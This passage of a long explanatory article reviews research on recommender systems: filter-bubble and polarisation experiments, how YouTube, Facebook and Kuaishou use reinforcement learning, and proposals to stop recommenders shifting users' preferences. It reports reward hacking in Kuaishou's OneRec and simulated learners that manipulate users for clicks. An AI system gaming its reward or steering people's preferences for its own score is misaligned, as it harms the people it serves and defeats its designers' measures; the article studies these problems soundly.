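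Viewing moved from the most popular 5% of titles to moderately popular ones, with almost no change for the less popular half of the catalogue. So the improved recommender made viewers less alike, contrary to what the simulations of popularity bias might suggest. Aridor and colleagues' explanation is that a weak model recommends hits when it has too little data to match a viewer with anything else, and a better model has to do this less often. Even the better model has too little data on titles with very few viewers.

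Individual viewers showed no sign of narrowing either. The number of different titles per person rose by 1.2%, twice as much as the number of plays, so the increase did not come only from people watching more. But a count of titles does not measure how different they are, and someone who watches six crime series instead of five has not broadened their taste much. Both groups also received recommendations throughout, from models trained on years of earlier recommendations, so the experiment measures the effect of better recommendations rather than the effect of the feedback loop itself.

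Researchers outside the companies often use automated accounts to study filter bubbles. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) had such accounts watch videos promoting misinformation and then videos debunking it. In some cases a filter bubble was detectable after 20 videos. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes another YouTube study in which earlier preferences seemed to stop affecting recommendations after enough new activity, and the bubble broke down. Automated accounts can show how quickly recommendations respond to a viewing history, but because they follow a script, they cannot show whether people would watch those videos or believe them.

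### Political attitudes

Seeing one-sided content and becoming polarised are different things. Polarisation can mean that people's positions move further apart or that they come to dislike the other side more. A study has to measure attitudes to detect either change.

*Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023) used 40,000 labelled news articles and found that simulated readers became more polarised as they kept using a recommender. Calibration, which matches the mix of recommended articles to a reader's interests, slowed this polarisation but did not stop it. The 2024 survey also describes a laboratory experiment in which YouTube's recommendations reinforced the existing political beliefs of 108 students, and a Facebook study in which people's own choices limited the opposing news they saw more than the ranking did.

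Larger field experiments have mostly found small effects or none. In a study reported in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months during the 2020 US election. People spent much less time on the platforms, but their positions and their feelings about the other party did not become significantly more or less polarised. In a companion study, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the posts that Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable change in attitudes. In 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues reported four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that imitated YouTube. Slanted recommendations affected what people watched but had little effect on their policy views, at least in the short term.

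Turning off a ranked feed may not undo its effects, however. In a 2023 experiment on X, published in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues tested switching between the chronological and ranked feeds in both directions. Over seven weeks, people who switched to the ranked feed moved towards more conservative positions on several issues, while people who switched to the chronological feed showed no comparable change. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. Because the recommender's influence persisted in whom users chose to follow, as in a feedback loop, an experiment that only removes the ranking would miss it. Neither switch significantly changed how people felt about the opposing party.

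People's feelings towards political opponents did change when researchers adjusted how much hostility they saw, rather than the whole ranking. In an experiment on X that Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published in 2025, a browser extension moved posts expressing hostility towards political opponents up or down the feed. After ten days, people who saw less of this material felt warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues likewise found that people felt worse about their opponents straight after reading the posts that the engagement ranking had picked. Both studies measured feelings during or soon after exposure, so they don't show how long the change lasts once the feed returns to normal.

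## What large platforms train their recommenders to do

Outsiders learn what companies train their recommenders to maximise mostly from papers by the companies' own engineers, since a field experiment can compare two feeds without revealing the training objective of either. In 2022, Gilbert and colleagues wrote that social media sites largely relied on conventional machine learning trained on watch histories, although Google was moving towards reinforcement learning. Engineers at several large platforms have described deployed reinforcement learning systems, but these usually control only part of what people see.

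### From weighted predictions to Facebook's notifications

The usual alternative is to rank content by a weighted sum of supervised predictions, as on Pinterest's home feed and in the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023. Kuaishou also uses questionnaires, and Instagram uses editable topic lists, to learn what users say interests them, but both platforms still rely heavily on behaviour.

Facebook once used models to predict the chance that a user would click a push notification and the chance of what the company called a meaningful interaction. It sent the notification if a weighted sum of the two was high enough. This rule ignores what the user would have done without the notification. Suppose one user has a 60% chance of clicking but opens the app every hour anyway, while another has a 20% chance and would otherwise stay away all week. The rule favours the first user, although the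 notification makes more difference to the second.

*Horizon* (2018), a paper on Facebook's software for reinforcement learning, describes the replacement. The learner either sends or drops each notification. It gains reward for the user's interactions and activity on Facebook, and pays a penalty for each notification it sends. It sends one if

$$\text{sigmoid}\big(Q(\text{send}) - Q(\text{drop})\big) \ge \text{threshold}$$

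where the sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The difference between the two values estimates what sending adds to the long-term reward. The software adjusts the threshold to keep the mix of decisions close to that of the old system, so the learner can't succeed just by sending far more notifications.

Facebook reported a significant rise in activity and meaningful interactions but gave no figure. The new policy performed about the same as the old one at first, then better with daily retraining on the results of its own decisions. The company also trained a similar learner on several weeks of data for notifications to people who manage Facebook pages, and daily, weekly and monthly measures improved.

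Rewarding activity gives the learner credit for any habit its notifications create of checking the app. But the results don't show how much of the gain came from planning ahead, because comparing sending a notification with dropping it could have helped even a learner that counted only the next hour's activity.

### Two reinforcement learners at YouTube

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a reinforcement learner that proposed videos for YouTube's homepage and for the list beside each video. It was one of many models that proposed candidates, and a separate model ranked them. Its reward reflected users' activity over the following 4 to 10 hours, and a video that nobody clicked added no reward of its own.

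The training method, REINFORCE, makes each logged recommendation more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Because some of the logs came from other recommenders, the new policy would, without a correction, be biased toward items they showed often. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten items worth 1 to 10 points and an old recommender that showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. The uncorrected policy would pick the best item 4.5% of the time and each of the two middle items 13.6% of the time. Reweighting the log corrects this, and the policy then learns to pick the best item.

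In a live test, this correction nearly tripled the share of proposals from outside the old model's top ranks. Watch time did not change significantly, but users watched 0.53% more videos. A further correction, which accounted for the model proposing several videos at once, raised watch time by 0.85% and slightly reduced the number of videos watched.

Both versions in each test were reinforcement learners with the same reward, so these figures measure the gain from better training, not an advantage over supervised learning. They also can't be added up. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, each improved version became the baseline for the next test.

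A second YouTube experiment, described in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), comes closer to isolating the effect of the time horizon. YouTube's ranking model combined predicted clicks, immediate engagement and several other predictions. For three weeks, and for a small share of users, the engineers replaced the immediate-engagement term with an estimate of long-term engagement. They left the other terms, the input data and the design of the neural network unchanged.

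The new term counted engagement on later visits, up to a limit of some days that the paper does not specify. Because visits can be minutes or days apart, the engineers discounted by elapsed time instead of by the number of recommendations. A reward at time $t_2$, seen from a visit at $t_1$, had the relative weight

$$\gamma^{(t_2-t_1)/c}$$

where $c$ sets the time scale. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c$ equal to one day, engagement a week later would keep about 48% of its weight.

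Sessions in the test group had more engagement time. The paper plots this gain over the three weeks but doesn't give a number. An objective that spans visits can reward slower changes in taste than Pinterest's, which ends with the session. YouTube's ranking model still used reinforcement learning in 2026.

### Reinforcement learning without a long horizon

Kuaishou uses reinforcement learning in a recommender called OneRec, but mostly to improve its choice of single videos. OneRec represents each video by three codes and generates the codes of the next video much as a language model generates words. *OneRec* (2025), the first paper on the system, reports a test on 1% of the main feed's traffic. The system raised total watch time by 1.68% over the existing recommender, and by 1.21% without the final stage of training on preferences.

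Engineers first train the model by supervised learning to reproduce videos that users were shown in the past. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), published that June, this alone cannot take it beyond the recommender that chose those videos. They therefore add a reinforcement learning stage. For a random 1% of users in the training data, OneRec generates 512 videos, and a second model gives each video a score $r_i$. OneRec then makes a video more likely if the following number is positive and less likely if it is negative:

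$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{512})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_{512})}$$

The second model learned to predict clicks, long views, likes and other responses through supervised training. The formula contains no reward from later videos, so OneRec learns to generate videos that a one-step predictor of engagement rates highly. Matveev and colleagues therefore say that it learns to agree with a ranker. They tested their own longer-horizon music recommender only on logged data and simulated responses.

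On its own, OneRec roughly matched Kuaishou's existing recommender on time spent, which rose by 0.01% in the main app and 0.06% in a lighter version, but likes fell by 2.0% and 2.6%. When the second model also selected from the videos OneRec proposed, time spent rose by 0.54% and 1.24%. The reinforcement learning stage accounted for a gain of about a quarter of a percent in each app.

The same report describes what its engineers call slight reward hacking, in which a learner raises its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. In a test that rewarded the predicted chance of a view, one change to the training raised that prediction by 5.6% but time spent in the app by only 0.04%. The learner was probably exploiting errors in the prediction model, which is a different problem from changing users.

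The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (August 2025) replaces predicted responses with real ones. It compares how long a user watched a video with how long they watched earlier videos of similar length. A 50-second view of a one-minute video scores 0.9 if it was at least as long as 90% of those earlier views. Roughly the top quarter of views in each batch of training data get a reward of +1, videos that users marked as disliked get −1, and the rest get 0. A general rise in watch time earns no additional reward, because the top quarter is always the same size.

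Two learners with equally short horizons can still affect behaviour quite differently, depending on the reward. In the main app, time spent rose by 0.27% with predicted responses as the reward and by 0.30% with real ones, but comments rose by 15.5% with predicted responses and only 0.9% with real ones.

### Why most feeds are mixtures

To say that a platform's algorithm "is reinforcement learning" leaves out several decisions that supervised models make:

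| System | Role of reinforcement learning | How far its reward reaches | Role of supervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **YouTube candidates, 2018** | Proposes some of the videos | 4 to 10 hours | Ranks the proposals |
| **YouTube ranking test, 2019** | Supplies one term of the ranking score | Several visits, up to a limit in days | Supplies the other terms |
| **Pinterest video feed, 2025** | Chooses the next video | One session | Simulates users for training |
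| **OneRec, June 2025** | Adjusts the video generator | One video | Trains the generator and scores its output |
| **OneRec-V2, August 2025** | Adjusts the video generator | One video | Trains the generator |

Newer versions are mixtures too. On Kwai, Kuaishou's app in Brazil, generated candidates make up 57% of the videos people see, and all still pass through separate ranking stages. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) added separate generators there for watch time, sharing and new videos, each with a quota. In a one-week test, the change raised usage time by 0.37% and the number of users still active after seven days by 0.19%.

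Kuaishou's search engine combines predictions of clicks, viewing time and relevance. *SaFRO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to decide how to combine them. Old logs can't show whether people would have come back under a new policy, so Kuaishou's engineers built a model to predict who would return the next day and also ran live tests.

Combining reinforcement learning with supervised learning can weaken a control incentive without removing it. If YouTube's learner had found that some videos made users watch more later, it could have proposed those videos, but the ranking model might have placed them too low for anyone to see. A supervised model can also have a long horizon if its labels count later behaviour, as they do at Spotify.

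### What a rise in engagement can mean

The live results above measure time spent, views, clicks, comments and return visits. They don't measure what people liked before and after, so they don't show whether a deployed reinforcement learner steered preferences. The polarising learner that Kasirzadeh and Evans studied existed only in a simulation.

Engineers sometimes treat engagement as evidence of enjoyment. Chen and colleagues concluded from a 0.53% rise in videos watched that YouTube's users were enjoying themselves more. But in their next experiment, watch time rose while the number of videos watched fell, so the conclusion depends on whether enjoyment is judged by videos watched or by watch time.

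Suppose a user clicks on 50 items a week, 40 of them on topics they liked before joining the platform. After an update to the recommender, they click on 60. If 50 of those are on the old topics, the recommender has probably become better at finding what they like. If only 30 are, it may have exploited a weakness, such as difficulty ignoring shocking headlines, or it may have introduced them to something they are glad to have found. The platform would record the same 20% rise in clicks in every case.

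Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, tried to distinguish better understanding from exploitation by measuring preferences before any recommendations. They used simulated users, because a simulation can present every item to a user separately without changing that user. The items with the highest chance of a click are the user's favourites. If $p_i$ is the chance of a click on item $i$ in a recommended list and $F$ is the set of favourites, then

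$$S = \frac{\sum_{i\in F} p_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

is the share of expected clicks that go to favourites. Zhu and colleagues call a recommender manipulative if it gets more clicks but a smaller share of them go to favourites, whether or not anyone intended this.

They also combine the two changes into a manipulation score. Let $C$ be the click rate, and let $S_0$ and $C_0$ be the values when the same items appear in order of the user's original preferences. The score is

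$$\exp\left(\max\left\{\frac{S_0-S}{S_0+S},\,0\right\}+\max\left\{\frac{C-C_0}{C+C_0},\,0\right\}\right)$$

If the share of favourites falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the click rate rises from 0.20 to 0.22, the score is 1.21. A score of 1 means that neither change occurred. Either change alone raises the score, so the two parts are more informative than the total. For example, a list that gets more clicks without losing any favourites also counts as somewhat manipulative.

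### Exploiting a weakness within one list

The first experiment uses the decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. The simulated user chooses between ways to travel and dislikes both long journeys and high prices. A fast option has a penalty of 0.1 for time and 0.8 for price, for a total of 0.9. A slow option has a penalty of 0.8 for time and 0.2 for price, for a total of 1.0, so the user prefers the fast one.

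The user decides by regret, the total amount by which an option is worse than each alternative in time and price. With only these two options, the fast one has a regret of 0.6 and about a 39% chance of a click, and the slow one has a regret of 0.7 and about a 35% chance. Adding a decoy with a time of 1.0 and a price of 0.4 leaves the slow option's regret at 0.7, because the slow option is better than the decoy in both respects. The fast option is more expensive than the decoy, so its regret rises to 1.0. If the user looks at all three, the chance of a click falls to 24% for the fast option and 33% for the slow one, making the slow one more likely to be clicked.

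Zhu and colleagues then trained two supervised recommenders on such choices. One scored each item separately, and the other considered the whole list. When all the training data came from a recommender that used decoys, the second got more clicks, but a smaller share of them were on favourites.

Simulated users fitted to real search logs showed a similar pattern. Ordering results to maximise clicks, instead of by original preference, raised the click rate from 19.6% to 23.2% and cut the share of favourites from 84% to 55%. The two supervised models fell in between. Neither planned beyond the current list, so a recommender does not need to plan far ahead to exploit a user's momentary weakness.

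### Shifts over many recommendations

Zhu and colleagues also measured how far users' preferences moved over several rounds. Their measure compares a user's ranked favourites before and after, giving most weight to the top of the list. It runs from 0 for no change to 1 for completely different favourites. In one experiment, they fitted simulated users to logs from games by the Chinese company NetEase and trained a reinforcement learner to maximise clicks. They then trained six supervised models on the data it produced. Only three of the six took into account clicks made during the test.

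| Recommender | Click rate | Share of clicks on favourites | Preference shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ranking by original preferences** | 43.8% | 100% | 0.650 |
| **Reinforcement learner** | 55.2% | 56.8% | 0.774 |
| **Supervised, ignoring new clicks** | 45.3–46.4% | 69.2–69.7% | 0.756–0.758 |
| **Supervised, using new clicks** | 48.1–49.5% | 61.1–67.4% | 0.764–0.769 |

Even ranking by original preferences shifted these users by 0.650, so most of the change did not depend on maximising clicks. The reinforcement learner added another 0.124, and the supervised models added 86% to 96% of that amount. Zhu and colleagues found that models tend to imitate whatever recommender collected their training data. A platform that switched from reinforcement learning to supervised learning but kept its old logs might therefore keep much of the old recommender's influence.

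In another simulation, it is less clear that the recommender's behaviour should be called "manipulation". Good items keep users in the app for longer, and some topics have better items than others, so a recommender that plans ahead steers users towards the better topics. The click rate is 38.6%, compared with 36.3% when recommendations follow users' original interests, and the share of clicks on their original favourites drops from 67% to 28%. Zhu and colleagues count this as manipulation. The engineers behind YouTube's 2019 experiment used a similar simulation and treated the higher quality of the recommended items as a benefit. These two measures are not enough to tell which description is right, because people may welcome a change that leads them to better material.

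Zhu and colleagues conclude that real users can be manipulated, but they tested only simulated ones. Two of their simulations are based on logs of real behaviour, which makes them more realistic than hand-written rules. However, a learner that maximises clicks may choose lists unlike any in the logs, and the simulated responses to those lists are guesses. *Horizon* describes the same problem at Facebook, where learners can give unrealistically high values to actions missing from their data. Part of the reinforcement learner's advantage may therefore come from errors in the simulation.

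### What an outside test would need

The test would have to assign real users at random to the deployed policy or to a one-step version with the same target, candidates and ranking formula. YouTube's 2019 experiment came close to this design, so a platform can run such a comparison. But the researchers would also have to measure preferences independently of the feed, for example by showing each person a random sample of items, one at a time, before and after the test. Measuring preferences again after everyone had spent some weeks on the same feed would show whether any difference lasted. The researchers would also need to follow up people who left, and to ask those whose tastes had changed whether they were glad about the change.

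The researchers would also need records of how the recommender made its choices. *Horizon* reports that Facebook's teams log the possible actions, the probability of each, the action taken and the reward. At YouTube, Chen and colleagues could not log these probabilities because many models contributed recommendations, so they estimated them. Gilbert and colleagues propose that companies publish "Reward Reports" for outside review. These would state what a system optimises, which feedback it uses and why its designers chose that specification. The company would update them as it learned how the system behaved.

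A difference between the two groups would show that the longer horizon changed preferences, but not that the policy benefited from the change. Showing a benefit would require the retraining test described earlier, with preferences held fixed, which a company could run only in a simulation.

Few outsiders could run the live part of the test, because academics generally lack access to real user data and large platforms, as Zou and Sun note. The effects may also be small. Kuaishou treats a 0.1% change in time spent as statistically significant, and a study with a few hundred volunteers could not detect a change that small.

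Researchers can instead build their own platform. *WatchLens* (2026) describes one and tests it with 1,000 popular short videos in five categories. One group of participants received recommendations from the same category as the current video, and the other received an even mix. Sessions lasted longer in the same-category group. Running their own platform lets researchers control every recommendation, but both policies in the test were simple rules, so the result is weak evidence about what a large platform's learner does. It is also unclear whether people watched longer because they preferred similar videos or because they found it harder to stop.

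## Planning ahead without an incentive to change users

A one-step recommender has no incentive to change its users, but it can't hold back a video to prevent boredom or account for the fact that a disappointed user may leave. Some researchers have therefore tried to keep the long horizon and deal with preference change directly. The frozen preference model was an early attempt, and later work treats it as one option among several.

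### Crediting only some effects of a recommendation

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides everything a system can affect into two parts. It calls one part, which includes users' preferences, delicate, because designers find it hard to specify what they want for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. The rest, such as how often somebody opens the app, is acceptable to influence.

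Their objective credits a recommendation with its effects on later clicks, except for effects that pass through the user's preferences. Let $z_t$ be the preferences at step $t$, $s_t$ the rest of the user's situation and $x_t$ the item shown. The two objectives, without discounting, are:

$$\text{ordinary: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, z_t, x_t)\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{path-specific: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, \bar z_t, x_t)\Big]$$

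Here $\bar z_t$ stands for the preferences the user would have had at step $t$ if the recommender had taken some default action. To score a candidate item, a computer first simulates the future after the default action and records the user's preferences. It then simulates the future after the candidate item, but uses the recorded preferences instead of those the item would have produced. The clicks in this second simulation give the score.

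In the earlier example of two videos, the sensational clip irritated the user and lowered the value of the rest of the session. If the designers don't count irritation as a preference, a recommender with this objective still takes the irritation into account and shows the explainer. In the outrage example, the extra clicks come from a changed interest, so the objective doesn't count them and the recommender shows the hobby content.

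The method depends on simulation because experiments on users can't measure these scores beyond a single step. To measure them over several steps, experimenters would need to observe a person whose loyalty to the app came from one series of recommendations and whose preferences came from another.

### Three ways to fill in the missing preferences

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three sources for $\bar z_t$. The most principled is a policy baseline, which simulates the user under a recommender the designers trust. If that is too difficult, designers can use a state baseline, which is a rule for how preferences usually develop. The simplest option is to assume preferences stay the same. A frozen preference model does this, so its objective is a special case of a path-specific objective.

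The three can lead to different recommendations. In an earlier example, a user's chance of clicking on politics rose from 0.20 to 0.80 over a year, and satire caused 0.03 of the monthly rise of 0.05. A recommender that planned the whole year in month 0 could expect these chances of a click on a political item in month 12:

| Preferences used for scoring | Assumption | Chance of a click |
|---|---|---|
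| **Ordinary reinforcement learning** | The recommender keeps showing satire | 0.80 |
| **Fixed preferences** | Nothing changes | 0.20 |
| **State baseline** | Interest rises by 0.02 a month without satire | 0.44 |
| **Policy baseline** | Random recommendations contain a third as much satire | 0.56 |

Comedy's figure is 0.50 throughout, so under either ordinary reinforcement learning or the policy baseline, the recommender would plan to show politics in month 12. But it could raise the score by choosing satire now only under ordinary reinforcement learning, because its choices do not affect the other three figures.

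Designers also have to decide whether to start from the preferences a user had originally or from those the user has at the time of each decision. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the second choice with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path brings a reward of 1 and a short path brings 10, but somebody is standing on the short path, and the robot can push them into a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person and takes the short path. A learner that scores its plans as if the person will stay put takes the long path. But if the person does end up in the river, even through a random action by the robot, this second learner takes the short path.

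A recommender of this kind can follow a user's new interests while still planning many steps ahead, but it also follows interests that it created by accident. If it showed outrage twice by chance, it would switch to outrage for good, as a one-step recommender does. A recommender that keeps to the user's original preferences would return to the hobby.

### Less drift in a simulated news feed

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, using the same kind of selection among neural networks. The new objective changed only how the simulation ranked the networks, scoring each one as if users had the filled-in preferences instead of those the network had helped to produce. A network still got credit for winning users' loyalty, which Farquhar and colleagues considered a fair reward for good service.

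The simulation ran with 100 random seeds. All three ways of filling in preferences reduced the drift in users' interests, with similar accuracy and less than 15% more training time. The policy baseline, which simulated random recommendations, did marginally better than the other two. The change in users' loyalty stayed about the same, as intended. Context swapping, the earlier remedy, reduced drift at first but eventually increased it.

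The new objective did not stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. An accurate network shows people the same topics repeatedly, and in this simulation repetition alone strengthens their interest in those topics. The experiment is also a better test of selection among recommenders than of planning, because the networks did not plan ahead. The robot example does involve planning, but it has only two positions for the person and three actions.

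### When unmotivated influence does harm

Removing the incentive to change users makes a recommender safe only if its remaining influence is harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call preferences stable when this condition holds. They compare stable preferences to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and already face influences from many directions.

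They also describe how this could fail. Suppose the content that most interests someone, given their current views, also radicalises them. A recommender would show it for the immediate clicks, and the person would become more radical even though the recommender was not rewarded for the change. One such case is enough to prove that preferences are unstable, but how to prove stability is an open problem. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, a perfect one-step recommender moved users' interests far from where they began, which is a reason not to assume that preferences are stable.

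In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit in 2024, the best plan includes harmful influence. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing this ambition and would hate being a poet. An assistant that scores its actions by his original ambition does best by encouraging him to become a poet and remain one. Scoring its actions by the preferences he would have had without the assistant gives the same result, because he would have kept the ambition.

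The assistant gets no credit for the change in Derek's preferences, so Farquhar and colleagues would classify it as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues define incentives more broadly: an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how the person's preferences develop. By that definition, the assistant has an incentive to influence Derek. The disagreement is partly about how to define "incentive", but a designer who checks only for credited changes would miss the change in Derek's preferences.

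### Penalising shifts in preferences

In their 2022 paper on preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues propose estimating how a recommender would influence users' preferences before deploying it, then training it to avoid unwanted shifts. A platform can't observe preferences, so the researchers infer them from logs of the lists people saw and the items they chose.

A neural network reads a user's history and estimates how likely each possible set of current preferences is. An assumed rule turns preferences into choices. If $u$ stands for the preferences and $x$ for an item, the chance that the user picks $x$ is proportional to

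$$(\text{share of the list taken up by } x) \times e^{\beta\, u\cdot x}$$

where $u\cdot x$ is the user's engagement with the item and $\beta$ measures how consistently people choose what they like. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match those in the log. Without an assumed rule, erratic choices between strong preferences could look the same as consistent choices between weak ones.

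The trained model can then simulate how people would respond to a new recommender. The recommender proposes a list, the model samples a choice from it, and both are added to the simulated history, which the model uses to estimate the next preferences. Carroll and colleagues also simulate what would have happened if the user had started with a different recommender. They first estimate the user's initial preferences from later behaviour, then run the simulation from there.

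The paper compares the simulated preferences with two baselines: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations, which it calls natural preference shifts. Ideally, the second baseline would describe the preferences of someone able to examine the whole catalogue, but no such data exist. Random recommendations at least remove the recommender's ability to choose what the user sees.

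Let $E$ be the total engagement with the chosen items under the user's actual preferences. Let $S_0$ and $S_{\text{rnd}}$ be the engagement the same items would have brought under the initial preferences and the random baseline. The penalty is proportional to the gap between $E$ and each of the other two:

$$E - \nu\,(E-S_0) - \nu\,(E-S_{\text{rnd}}) \;=\; (1-2\nu)\,E + \nu\,S_0 + \nu\,S_{\text{rnd}}$$

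The experiments used $\nu = 1/3$, which weights all three scores equally. The recommender then does best by recommending items that suit the user under all three sets of preferences.

### The same penalty with a short and a long horizon

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. Engagement is highest when an item points the same way as the user's preferences and negative when it points the opposite way. Users begin at around 130 degrees and gradually adopt preferences they expect the feed to satisfy. They choose more consistently when their preferences are near 80 degrees and most consistently near 270, so a recommender can get the most engagement there.

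Under random recommendations, users tended to drift towards 80 degrees. A reinforcement learner with $\gamma = 0.99$ drove them strongly towards 270 degrees, and a one-step recommender, with $\gamma = 0$, did so less strongly. The table gives the total scores with and without the penalty. The published totals differ slightly from the sums of the rounded scores.

| Score | One-step | Reinforcement learning | One-step with penalty | Reinforcement learning with penalty |
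|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Engagement under actual preferences** | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| **Under initial preferences** | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| **Under the random baseline** | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| **Sum** | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the longer horizon raised engagement by 31%, but the recommended items would have had almost no value to users with their initial preferences. With the penalty, the reinforcement learner had the highest sum of all four recommenders. The two penalised recommenders had the same target, so the difference between 12.90 and 16.05 comes from the horizon. A recommender that plans ahead can avoid an item today because of where it would move the user's preferences five steps later, which a one-step recommender can't do.

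A long horizon can help a recommender avoid unwanted shifts in users as well as exploit them. Carroll and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that avoiding them requires a reward that eventually reflects the harm done by the influence. Engagement falls when clickbait makes users lose trust, so a reward based on engagement already reflects that harm. But a shift that makes users easier to please doesn't lower engagement, so the designer has to add a penalty for it to the reward.

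The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise this same sum, so their high sums are not independent evidence that users were better off. The penalty also cut the reinforcement learner's engagement by 30%, to below that of the ordinary one-step recommender. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight loss, but it is much larger than the gains in engagement that platforms report from reinforcement learning. The one-step recommender's engagement rose with the penalty, which may mean little, since they describe that recommender's behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

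They also designed the simulated users so that a reinforcement learner would gain by shifting them. They acknowledge that some real settings may not offer such a gain and that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways.

### How far to trust a learned user model

The results in the table assume exact knowledge of how the simulated users change. The penalty worked nearly as well when Carroll and colleagues trained the reinforcement learner on their learned user model instead. The sum was then 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it.

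The learned model was less reliable for evaluation. It estimated the sum at 7.17 for the unpenalised recommender, more than twice the true value, and at 15.15 for the penalised one. Its estimates ranked the two correctly, but a platform relying on them would have underestimated how far the unpenalised recommender departed from the baselines.

The logs also made the task easier than it would be on most platforms. Half of them came from a recommender that showed an even mix of all content 80% of the time, so the model had plenty of data resembling the random baseline. A platform that has always personalised its feed would have much less such data. The assumed choice rule could also be wrong, although moderate errors in it made the test results only slightly worse.

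Researchers are still developing learned user models, though not necessarily to protect users' preferences. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender on simulated engagement. To check that the simulated users respond to their own histories, the study changed five-star ratings to one star in categories that people had strongly liked. The simulated engagement changed accordingly. The trained recommender also earned more total reward than the alternatives over long simulated sessions, but the simulator calculated that reward. The paper describes its user model as a useful proxy for reward, "not an oracle". A more accurate model would help to estimate unwanted shifts in preferences, but it would also help a recommender that isn't penalized for causing shifts to find those that increase its reward.

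### Disputes over the baseline

Ashton and Franklin think penalising the wrong kind of shift is promising, but they object to using random recommendations to define which shifts are natural. Random recommendations might never produce a change that the user would welcome, such as learning to like mushrooms, and the penalty would then discourage that change.

Random recommendations aren't neutral either, because they reflect the mix of items in the catalogue. If six in ten items are outrage, ten random recommendations would typically raise the click rate for outrage from 0.4 to its maximum of 0.9, and the new habit would count as natural under this baseline. Using initial preferences avoids this problem, but Carroll and colleagues call them a very crude baseline, since a system that only tried to match them would try to keep people as they were. Combining the two baselines hedges against the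 flaws of each but doesn't settle which changes are acceptable.

Two of the eight rules in the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues are stricter. One allows only policies under which a person's preferences develop exactly as they would without the system. The other allows influence, but only if the policy is at least as good as having no system by every set of preferences the person could come to hold. Both often allow the system only to do nothing, which is hard to define for a feed because it has to show something. The baseline could be a chronological feed, a random one or no app at all.

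Kanwal and Tran consider the second rule too cautious. They would instead let a system pursue a person's estimated well-being over a whole course of events, within limits. One limit concerns conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. If $D_t$ measures how strongly these recommend different actions at step $t$, the system must keep

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_t \le \varepsilon$$

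where the designer chooses the tolerance $\varepsilon$. A feed that strengthened someone's craving for gossip while they were trying to read more books would use up this allowance. A feed that made reading more enjoyable would not. The limit needs no random feed for comparison, but it requires a measure of people's values as well as their clicks. Kanwal and Tran present it as a mathematical sketch and have not tested it.

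Engineers already have methods for planning under such limits. *Trajectory-Based Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) proposes guiding a user towards a goal by model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a few steps ahead. The planned step determines a short list of items, the user picks one, and the next plan starts from that choice. The method allows constraints, which could in principle include a cap on how much the user's preferences change. The 2026 optimal-control design for social networks described earlier already penalises departures from the opinions users would have held without recommendations. Both designs still need a model that predicts changes in users and someone to decide which changes are acceptable.

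### Reinforcement learning for everyone except the user

Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest dividing the recommender into several models to avoid the problem. Each would represent one group with an interest in the recommendations, such as users, content creators or society at large. The users' model would not use reinforcement learning, while the others could plan ahead. The combined system would keep some of the benefits of planning and, they hope, would not learn to manipulate users. They offered this as a research direction without testing it, and apparently nobody has published a test since.

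The closest precursor, *Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems* (2021), is a simulation study that trains a reinforcement learner on a weighted combination of users' and creators' interests. The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0 (users only) to 1 (creators only). To keep the calculation manageable with many creators, the study counts only the recommended creator's gain from each recommendation. But the learner plans ahead for both users and creators, so the study does not show what would happen if only the creators' part of the objective were long-term.

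A weakness of the proposal is that creators often benefit from changes in users. Every click by a user is also a click on some creator's item, so a model that maximises creators' total clicks over time has the same objective as an ordinary engagement learner. In the outrage example, that model assigns opening with outrage a value 0.4 clicks higher than opening with the hobby, assuming the best continuation in each case. The users' one-step model assigns it a value 0.1 clicks lower. If the system adds the two values with equal weight, it opens with outrage and continues with it, as the reinforcement learner did.

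Whether the division helps therefore depends on what the other models are rewarded for. If a model were rewarded for how often new creators' videos appear in people's feeds, instead of how often people click on them, changing users' tastes would do less to increase its reward. The change could still increase the reward if it kept people in the app for longer. A path-specific objective could exclude that increase too, but it would again require estimating what users would otherwise have preferred.
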